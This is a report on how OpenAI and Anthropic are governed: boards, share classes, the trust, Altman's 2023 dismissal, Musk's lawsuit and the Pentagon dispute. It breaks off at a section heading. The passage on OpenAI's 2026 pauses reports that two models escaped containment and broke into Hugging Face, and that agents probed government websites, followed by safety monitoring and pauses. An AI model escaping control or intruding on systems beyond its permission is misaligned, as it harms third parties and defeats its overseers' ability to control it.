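When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. In October 2025, after a long dispute, a recapitalisation removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a warrant (a right to acquire more shares later) in addition to its 26% stake, according to jeanne-s (2026), an independent guide to the governance of both developers.

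Microsoft's stake later fell to 24%, probably because OpenAI issued new shares to other investors. If those shares diluted the Foundation's stake at the same rate, the Foundation now holds about 23%.

The Foundation controls the board through special shares that nobody else holds, which let it appoint and dismiss directors. It can also veto major transactions. Microsoft, the staff and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which held 11% in early 2026, together own more than half of the company but elect no directors.

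The Foundation's directors choose their own colleagues and successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, therefore call OpenAI's directors self-perpetuating. No shareholder, member or official can vote them out, although a state attorney general could take them to court.

The Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Altman sits on both. Fried and Reiter found that by May 2026 the Foundation had put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. At the recapitalisation, the exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who attends the company's board only as an observer. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its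 board as an IPO looms*). The Foundation then had ten directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board if nobody else had moved.

The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's makes the Foundation a weaker check on the company. A Foundation director who thought the company had made a bad decision would usually have helped make it. But a separate nonprofit board would know only what the company chose to report. OpenAI's old nonprofit board already had the power to dismiss Altman, so the overlap matters mostly for smaller decisions that the same people make and then review.

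The two boards are separate mainly through the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, but it can now block any company action related to safety and security, including the release of a model that the company considers safe. This power is more precise than the right to dismiss directors, because the committee can object to one product without challenging the people in charge.

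### Conditions set by two states

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say in the recapitalisation because they oversee nonprofits. They could not simply forbid it, but a lawsuit from either could have delayed it for years. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with hardly any control over the company. The attorneys general negotiated changes to it, and jeanne-s lists most of their conditions:

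- The Foundation keeps the power to hire and fire the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns.
- The safety committee can halt a release.
- The attorneys general get 21 days' notice before any major change to the Foundation's rights.
- They meet OpenAI's leaders regularly and can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to assess big decisions.

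Delaware also gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, do not sit on the company's board. The two directors appointed in July do not count toward this requirement because they joined both boards.

The second condition makes OpenAI's duty stricter than that of an ordinary public benefit corporation, which only has to balance its purpose against profit. But the directors decide which matters count as safety. Choosing a release date, for example, is both a commercial and a safety decision, and a board that wanted to release early could treat it as mainly commercial.

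The notice period matters most if the directors want to change the rules. They could agree to give up some of the Foundation's rights, and no shareholder or trustee could stop them, but the attorneys general would have three weeks to object or sue. jeanne-s thinks the two states have much less influence now that the recapitalisation is complete, because OpenAI no longer needs anything from them. A stock market listing could show whether that is right. Dina reported that OpenAI was considering listing as early as 2027, and new investors might ask for voting rights that only the Foundation now has.

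### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has completed its listing, so the arrangements in its prospectus are in force. It filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November, and then sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, The Tech Portal reported. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

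Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders, staff and investors | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
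| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share only in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Existing investors therefore had a chance to refuse an arrangement that left them in a permanent minority. Some may have trusted the founders, and others may have wanted a listing that would let them sell.

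Unlike the ten-vote shares at Meta and Alphabet, the Class F share has a voting weight that adjusts. If the Class A shares carry *V* votes in total, the Class F share carries (50.1 / 49.9) × *V*, or about 1.004*V*. When Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, the founders' share gains slightly more than a billion votes, so neither selling stock nor giving it away can erode their majority. The co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and Lichtenberg pointed out that each could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote.

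The seven co-founders jointly decide how to vote the Class F share. Each has one vote, and a majority settles most questions, though some need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four founders who agree can therefore usually control 50.1% of the general vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, need two other founders to form a majority.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A votes. For example, if three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and 60% of Class A votes are in favour, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes with 60%. Ordinary shareholders can then decide the matter, but the founders still have a large say through their own stock. Each held about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, according to Financial Express, or about 22% for all seven. When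 all seven vote together, those shares add about 11 percentage points to their 50.1%.

Amazon and Google have much less voting power in Anthropic than their investments would suggest. Their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes, but these count towards the 49.9% and do not reduce the founders' voting power. Amazon's stake is also capped at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic put a further 847 million non-voting Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

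### What happens when the founders leave

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a co-founder loses their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The share would therefore last almost a year and a half after most of the founders had gone.

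Ordinary shareholders would then decide general matters, but Anthropic has made it hard for them to take over quickly. KSL reported that the company's board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so only one group would face election in any year. If the trust still chose four of the seven directors, shareholders would elect only three, or about one a year. If the trust no longer chose any, a hostile buyer would still have to win two annual elections to get a majority. Many large American companies have abandoned this arrangement, known as a staggered board, because it protects directors from the shareholders who elect them.

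Anthropic has also planned for what happens in case the trust's share passes to someone who does not support the company's mission. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the rules on public purpose in Anthropic's founding documents. Those rules might restrain a new owner, but they would not determine who sits on the board.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can end the trust

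The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, four of which were occupied when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees were Neil Shah, the chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October. Anthropic picked the first trustees when it set up the trust in 2023. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company.

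The trust elects four of the seven directors. The holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, but in practice the founders can choose them without any other shareholder's help. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these seats, and Anthropic had not named the third director when it drew up the prospectus.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act through the directors they choose and the advice they give. The founders also have some influence over the choice of directors, because Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates them. Anthropic is a controlled company, so that committee does not have to consist of independent members. The founders' influence may matter a great deal if the trustees wait for the company to suggest candidates, but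 little if they look for their own.

Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this power a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They noted in May 2026 that the full terms were not public.

Outside investors no longer seem able to use that switch by themselves. On general matters they can cast at most 49.9% of the votes, so they could not reach any supermajority without the founders. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, and the rules for amending it are separate from those for the founders' share. But after a close reading of the prospectus, the newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could still overrule the trust if the employees backed them.

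The employees would do this through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Class E shares expire when the founders' share does, so thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

If this reading is right, the power to end the trust has passed from investors to the founders. The founders can now use it against the trustees who are supposed to check them, whereas it used to protect investors from trustees who cost them too much money. The employees might refuse to help, but they work for managers the founders appoint, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's success. They are most likely to support the trustees if they believe the founders have betrayed the mission, which is also when the trust would be needed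 most.

### Which votes would replace each chief executive?

A quick way to compare these structures is to count the people who would have to agree to dismiss Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, assuming every director votes.

OpenAI's company board can dismiss Altman, which would take five votes if the board has nine members. If the board refused, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with others who would dismiss him, but this would take six of the Foundation's ten directors. This second route could succeed only if somebody changed their mind. If only four of the nine company directors were willing to dismiss Altman, Kolter's vote would bring the Foundation's total to five out of ten, one short of a majority.

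Delaware's condition could change that. With two Foundation directors outside the company's board, the company would have eight directors. If they split four to four, the two others could create a six-to-four majority on the Foundation's board, enough to replace the company's directors and dismiss Altman. Moving one director off the company's board could therefore let the Foundation check the company's vote instead of repeating it. Shares owned by Microsoft, SoftBank or the staff would not count in either board's vote.

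At Anthropic, four of the seven directors can dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. The trust elects four directors, who could do this even if the three elected by the founders all objected. If the trust's directors refused, the trustees could replace them. Assuming the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them would be enough, whether or not the fifth trustee seat is filled. Replacing the directors and the chief executive in this way would not require a shareholder vote.

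The other co-founders could not do the same. If all six turned against Amodei, they would control the Class F share and could take away his board seat. But they would elect only three directors, so they would need a fourth vote from someone the trust had chosen. The founders also could not use their 50.1% to save Amodei if the trust's directors decided to dismiss him. They would have to try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, or threaten to leave.

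The trust has the last word on the choice of Anthropic's chief executive, unless the founders and employees overrule it. A sale of the company is different, because under Delaware law a merger normally needs the approval of the board and then of the shareholders. Four directors and four founders would have to agree to sell Anthropic, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block a sale.

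| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest board majority to dismiss the chief executive | Five of nine directors | Four of seven directors |
| Who can replace those directors | The Foundation's board | The trust, for four of the seven |
| Who picks the guardians | The guardians themselves | The guardians themselves, after consulting the company |
| Who can overrule the guardians | Nobody inside the company, though the states can sue | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
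| What outside shareholders' votes can decide | No board seats | Three board seats and general matters, but only if the founders cannot agree |

These are legal minimums, and a board may have the votes to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to make the dismissal last, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. On paper, however, neither chief executive controls his company the way Musk controls SpaceX. Each could be dismissed by fewer than ten people, most of whom he did not formally appoint.

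### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can be too bold, whereas most critics expect them to be too weak. In their account, a company that installs guardians assumes that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors would not do so, and that somebody else can represent society instead. They dispute the last assumption because society did not elect the guardians and cannot dismiss them, which makes them "agents without principals". A company also cannot pay guardians for success, because benefit to humanity, unlike profit, is not easy to measure.

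People in that position may give in to pressure, but they are also free to cause great damage for a cause. Fried and Reiter describe two kinds of damage. Guardians can harm investors while advancing the mission, which may be acceptable because the company gave them the power to do that. They can also harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They call the danger of this happening "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the first company where they think it did.

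Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. After they sold shares to the public in 1984, they kept control through a second class of stock, much as Zuckerberg does at Meta. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to keep a separate Ben & Jerry's board, with a majority of independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever ran the finances and operations, but the directors could override it to protect the company's "social mission" and the integrity of the brand.

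For about twenty years, the Ben & Jerry's board and its owner, Unilever, settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents boycotted Unilever, several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the board and Unilever sued each other. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, so the board's decision had the opposite of its intended effect. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company, so the board can no longer harm the rest of the group.

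Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's directors caused two problems when they dismissed Altman. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and several of the researchers best known for caring about safety later left to start rival companies.

Both cases support the claim that guardians can do harm, but they are weaker evidence that guardians have too much power, because in each case the guardians started a fight and lost it. Unilever kept enough control over the business to bypass the directors, and OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave. The worst outcome seems to come when guardians are strong enough to defy the owners but too weak to win. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had also controlled the company's contracts, they could have ended sales in Israel, which would have cost Unilever money but would not have been double trouble.

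The estimate of the damage is also uncertain. During the dispute, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. But Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after it failed to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the dispute cannot explain the whole loss. Fried has disclosed that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

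Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only three cases, because companies rarely combine outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia belong to organizations with a mission, but have no outside investors to harm. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have both outside investors and a controlling foundation or trust, but their missions and profits are mostly aligned.

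Fried and Reiter's remedy is a kill switch that lets investors dismiss the guardians. This should make guardians less likely to start a fight, and investors can remove them if they start one anyway. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians who fear dismissal will also be less willing to defend the mission. They predicted that few companies would install guardians without a kill switch. Anthropic has since given its founders a permanent majority on general matters, which weakens the protection the switch gives investors. Its trustees still have reason to be cautious, but they now have to consider the founders and employees rather than the investors.

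### Guardians who do too little

Other scholars fear that guardians will have little real power. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter quote, argue that directors appointed for the public interest usually have no shareholders behind them and no money to withhold, "rendering their influence largely symbolic". Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter also cite, points to pressure from investors, founders and suppliers. Venture capital firms pay in stages and can hold back the next payment, and a founder the company cannot do without can refuse to cooperate.

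The record at OpenAI partly supports this worry. The company abolished its cap on investors' profits after SoftBank made part of its investment conditional on the change. jeanne-s concluded that the Foundation would struggle to enforce a decision that badly hurt investors. But investors did not get the right to elect directors, and the recapitalisation gave the Foundation a written say over releases. Two states now monitor how the Foundation uses that power.

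There is less evidence about Anthropic's trust. None of Anthropic's official statements about its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons mentioned the trust, and it looked to jeanne-s as though Dario Amodei had decided the matter. But the trust did not yet elect most of the board, and it could have advised him privately. thezvi considers the trustees well suited to ordinary good governance but not to judging AI safety. If so, they may catch a dishonest executive more easily than a dangerous model, because recognising that a model is dangerous takes technical knowledge they would have to get from the company.

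These two worries are more compatible than they seem. The directors of Ben & Jerry's raised no public objection for two decades and then took a drastic step. Guardians who can replace a company's leaders but cannot block individual decisions have few options between staying quiet and causing a crisis, and most sensible people would stay quiet for as long as they could. Anthropic's trustees are in roughly that position. OpenAI's safety committee has a middle option, because it can halt a release without removing anyone.

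Even guardians who judged every case well would not protect the public much if only one or two developers had them. Fried and Reiter point out that companies without guardians would quickly take any profitable opportunity that a guarded company gave up. They think governments should not expect many companies to install guardians voluntarily, especially guardians whom investors cannot remove.

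## Disputed decisions and who prevailed

OpenAI's directors have used their power to dismiss a chief executive only once, in November 2023, and they reinstated him five days later. The decision is among the best documented in the industry because most of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that autumn. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not.

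Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the request of other directors, he wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) trial coverage. The board relied partly on that report when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour led to the dismissal, with "no one single cause", according to Click2Houston (2026).

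McCauley gave more specific testimony, describing lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She also said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board really oversaw the for-profit company, just as the risks from AI were about to increase. The directors therefore had to judge both Altman's honesty and their own ability to supervise him. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

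The directors had only their vote to rely on. They had not won over the staff or Microsoft beforehand, and they explained little afterwards. According to Courthouse News, Satya Nadella testified that he could not get specific reasons from them and called the episode "amateur city".

Altman's supporters had far more options than the directors. Nadella tried to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and hundreds of them threatened to leave, so Microsoft might have gained most of what made OpenAI valuable. The directors had few alternatives. OpenAI held merger talks with Anthropic in 2023, as Sutskever confirmed in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but the talks did not lead to a deal.

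Sutskever then voted to bring Altman back. He testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He also had money at stake. His shares were worth about $5 billion by November 2025, though much less at the time of the vote.

The board's defeat was partial. Toner and McCauley resigned and Sutskever lost his seat, but Altman had to accept an internal investigation, as Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Altman rejoined the board only in March 2024, after the law firm that ran the investigation concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

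Microsoft's gains were mostly informal. The plan for an enlarged board gave no seats to Microsoft or other investors, according to Meyer's *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (2023). Microsoft pushed for a non-voting observer seat and gave it up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

Nadella also had some say over who joined the new board. According to GeekWire, he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. Greene had run Google's cloud business, and Gordon had been a director of Amazon. Neither joined, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later did. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. If so, Microsoft influenced the choice but did not control it.

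Altman, the staff and Microsoft prevailed over the board. People Matters described the negotiations as involving employees, investors and directors. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. Microsoft stood to gain whether Altman returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft, so Nadella had less need to demand it. The staff's threat to leave probably did the most to change the outcome, because Microsoft's offer would have had little effect if nobody had wanted to accept it.

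### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to end the nonprofit's control suited Altman and the investors, who wanted a more conventional company that could raise money easily. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the change would encourage OpenAI to cut corners on safety. On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

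The states had leverage because they could cause delay, and SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025. The former employees were on the winning side, but the attorneys general would probably have acted without their brief.

OpenAI's investors gained more financially than they did in control. The profit cap ended, and Microsoft gained rights to technology that OpenAI develops after it reaches artificial general intelligence, which the original agreements had excluded.

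David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in this deal, and in Microsoft's 2023 investment, without properly assessing what it received in return. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, so the nonprofit may have had little ability to bargain for itself.

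The two states got their way on who appoints the directors, and the investors on how the profits are divided. Altman got a company that could raise money more easily, but he could not remove it from the nonprofit's control.

### Musk's bid and his lawsuit

Musk and OpenAI's other founders first fought over control in 2017. That August, an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game, and the founders concluded that they needed a far bigger computer to make further progress. They discussed creating a for-profit company to pay for it. Sutskever testified that Musk insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. Altman testified that the other founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Although Musk had donated $38 million, the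 others did not accept his terms, and he left the board in early 2018.

In February 2025, Musk led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The board rejected the offer within days. Musk's money gave him little power because the nonprofit had no shareholders who could accept the offer against the directors' wishes. But the bid put a public price on the nonprofit's holding while the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring, which may have strengthened the case for giving the nonprofit a larger share.

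In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk sought $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring. In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed, according to Michigan Public (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had known of OpenAI's plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline. Gonzalez Rogers said a substantial amount of evidence supported that finding, according to Fortune (2026). Nadella had testified that Musk never contacted him to object to any of Microsoft's deals with OpenAI.

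Altman and Microsoft won the case, but the jury did not decide whether they had done anything wrong. It never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested. The witnesses' testimony about earlier decisions is therefore more useful than the verdict.

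### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over who sets the limits on military use of a model. Anthropic banned the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor. The department would not accept those limits.

The government then used its power as a buyer. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Losing the Pentagon's business was a modest cost for Anthropic, but the ban on contractors could have driven away ordinary corporate customers.

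Anthropic went to court, and in March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. Anthropic had also filed a narrower case in Washington over a separate Pentagon declaration. In April an appeals court there declined to suspend that declaration for the time being, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it would evaluate hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

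In late August, Lin ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reported. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

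Even so, a Pentagon official said after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The Washington case was still pending when Lin ruled, and the ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. By June, the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competing AI providers, MeriTalk reported.

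Anthropic kept its limits and the Pentagon found other suppliers, so each side prevailed on the matter it could decide alone. The government could not make Anthropic change its terms, although it had more ways to punish the company than any investor or supplier has. Chinese developers have much less protection from government pressure, as Jack Ma found when regulators stopped Ant Group's listing.

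### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies then signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

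OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Training resumed at the start of October.

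These decisions took time and money while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about a fifth of what the monitored models use. But nobody inside the company is known to have opposed the pauses, so it is hard to say who prevailed.

It is also unclear who made the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's account of the August pause describes the duties of its safety, security and research teams but does not mention the board or the committee. Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The committee may still have pressed for a pause in private.

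On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Christiano's arrival could also make it easier to dismiss Altman. If Christiano has no seat on the company's board and neither board has otherwise changed, the Foundation's eleven directors are the company's nine plus Christiano and Kolter. Those two and four of the nine would have six of the eleven votes, enough to replace the company's directors.

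Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, praised both pauses. But she told NPR that the main developers are locked in a race and questioned whether the public can trust them to act safely when a competitor is close behind, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

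### Counting the wins

| Dispute | Founder or chief executive | Board | Investors | Staff | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Altman won | Lost | Microsoft won | Won | No part |
| Ending nonprofit control, 2024–25 | Altman lost on control | Lost on control | Lost on control, won on profits | Former staff backed the winning side | Won on control |
| Musk's bid, 2025 | Altman won, Musk lost | Won | Musk's partners lost | No known part | No part |
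| Musk's lawsuit, 2024–26 | Altman won, Musk lost | Won | Microsoft won | No part as a group | Courts decided |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Split (Dario Amodei) | No known part | No known part | No known part | Split |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | No known opponent | Role unknown | Role unknown | Some had asked for a slower pace | No known part |

Excluding the pauses, the sitting chief executive won three of the five disputes, lost one and split one. Altman won two against Musk, and he won the third because of the staff and Microsoft. OpenAI's board won twice, both times on Altman's side, and lost twice. Investors won two, lost one and split one. The state won one and split one, not counting the courts' role in deciding disputes between others. The staff won the only dispute in which they acted together.

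Three wins in five (60%) is almost no evidence of how often chief executives get their way. Even if the five disputes were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The disputes also overlap, since four of the five concern OpenAI and Altman.

The larger problem is that we know only about the disputes that became public. Suppose a chief executive has 100 disagreements with others and wins 90. If the public hears of one in 30 wins and one in five defeats, it will learn of three wins and two defeats. If the chief executive wins only 30, but the public hears of one in ten wins and one in 35 defeats, it will again learn of three wins and two defeats. A record like this one is therefore compatible with a chief executive who nearly always wins and with one who usually loses.

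The table also includes no cases from SpaceX, Meta or Alphabet. Directors who know that a founder can replace them have little reason to start a fight they will lose. When people at these companies do resist, outsiders may not hear about it until much later, as with DeepMind's talks over its independence from Google. Adding such cases would raise the number of wins for founders and parent companies.

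### Matters that never came to a vote

A chief executive who decides what directors learn can keep a matter from reaching a board decision, since directors cannot object to something they have not heard about.

Toner gave several examples in a 2024 podcast. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Fortune (2024) reported that she also said Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

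At the trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that if this was true, the board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Because the jury decided the case on its timing, it made no finding on the allegation.

The launch of ChatGPT is the best-known example, but it is weak evidence that managers deliberately concealed decisions from the board. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and its technology was similar to that of models the company already sold, so managers may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. Yet the directors had no say in a launch that did more than almost any other decision to turn OpenAI into a consumer business.

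The Startup Fund is a stronger example, because directors need to know about a chief executive's outside interests to judge his independence. OpenAI has said that Sam Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up control in 2024.

The directors kept secrets from Altman too. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had not shown his report to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. If he was right, the board could dismiss Altman only by surprising him. That may help explain why it had not won over the staff or Microsoft.

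Directors may miss problems even when nobody hides them. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools, so neither managers nor directors could have known everything the models were doing. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped with problems that nobody had detected.

### Which view the disputes support

The disputes best fit the divided-authority view, mainly because different parties won, as pluralists would expect. The staff and Microsoft reversed a decision by OpenAI's board, two states stopped a plan that Altman and the board both wanted, and a court protected Anthropic from the government.

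These disputes fit poorly with the strict view that one united group is in control. Musk tried for years to take over OpenAI or remove its leaders, and Anthropic's competitors took over its work for the Pentagon. The looser version of that view fits better, because Nadella and Altman discussed who should join a board that was supposed to be independent of them both. Outside pressure explains why the board could not make Altman's dismissal last, but it less easily explains why Anthropic gave up a customer rather than change its terms.

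However, the decisional method's bias towards the divided-authority view makes this support weaker than it looks, and the support comes from only two developers.

OpenAI's pauses fit the divided-authority view worst. They were among the most important decisions of 2026, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, its executives made them without being forced to by a director, investor or official. The committee may have insisted on the pauses or only learned of them afterwards. The committee's minutes would help show which, and so would a case where Altman wanted to resume training and the committee refused.

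## How much say investors and suppliers have

Investors and suppliers get most of their rights from private contracts, so their influence on a developer's decisions is harder to trace than a director's vote. They can gain a say by holding votes, sitting on the board, negotiating rights in a contract, or supplying something the developer cannot do without.

### Votes, seats, contracts and dependence

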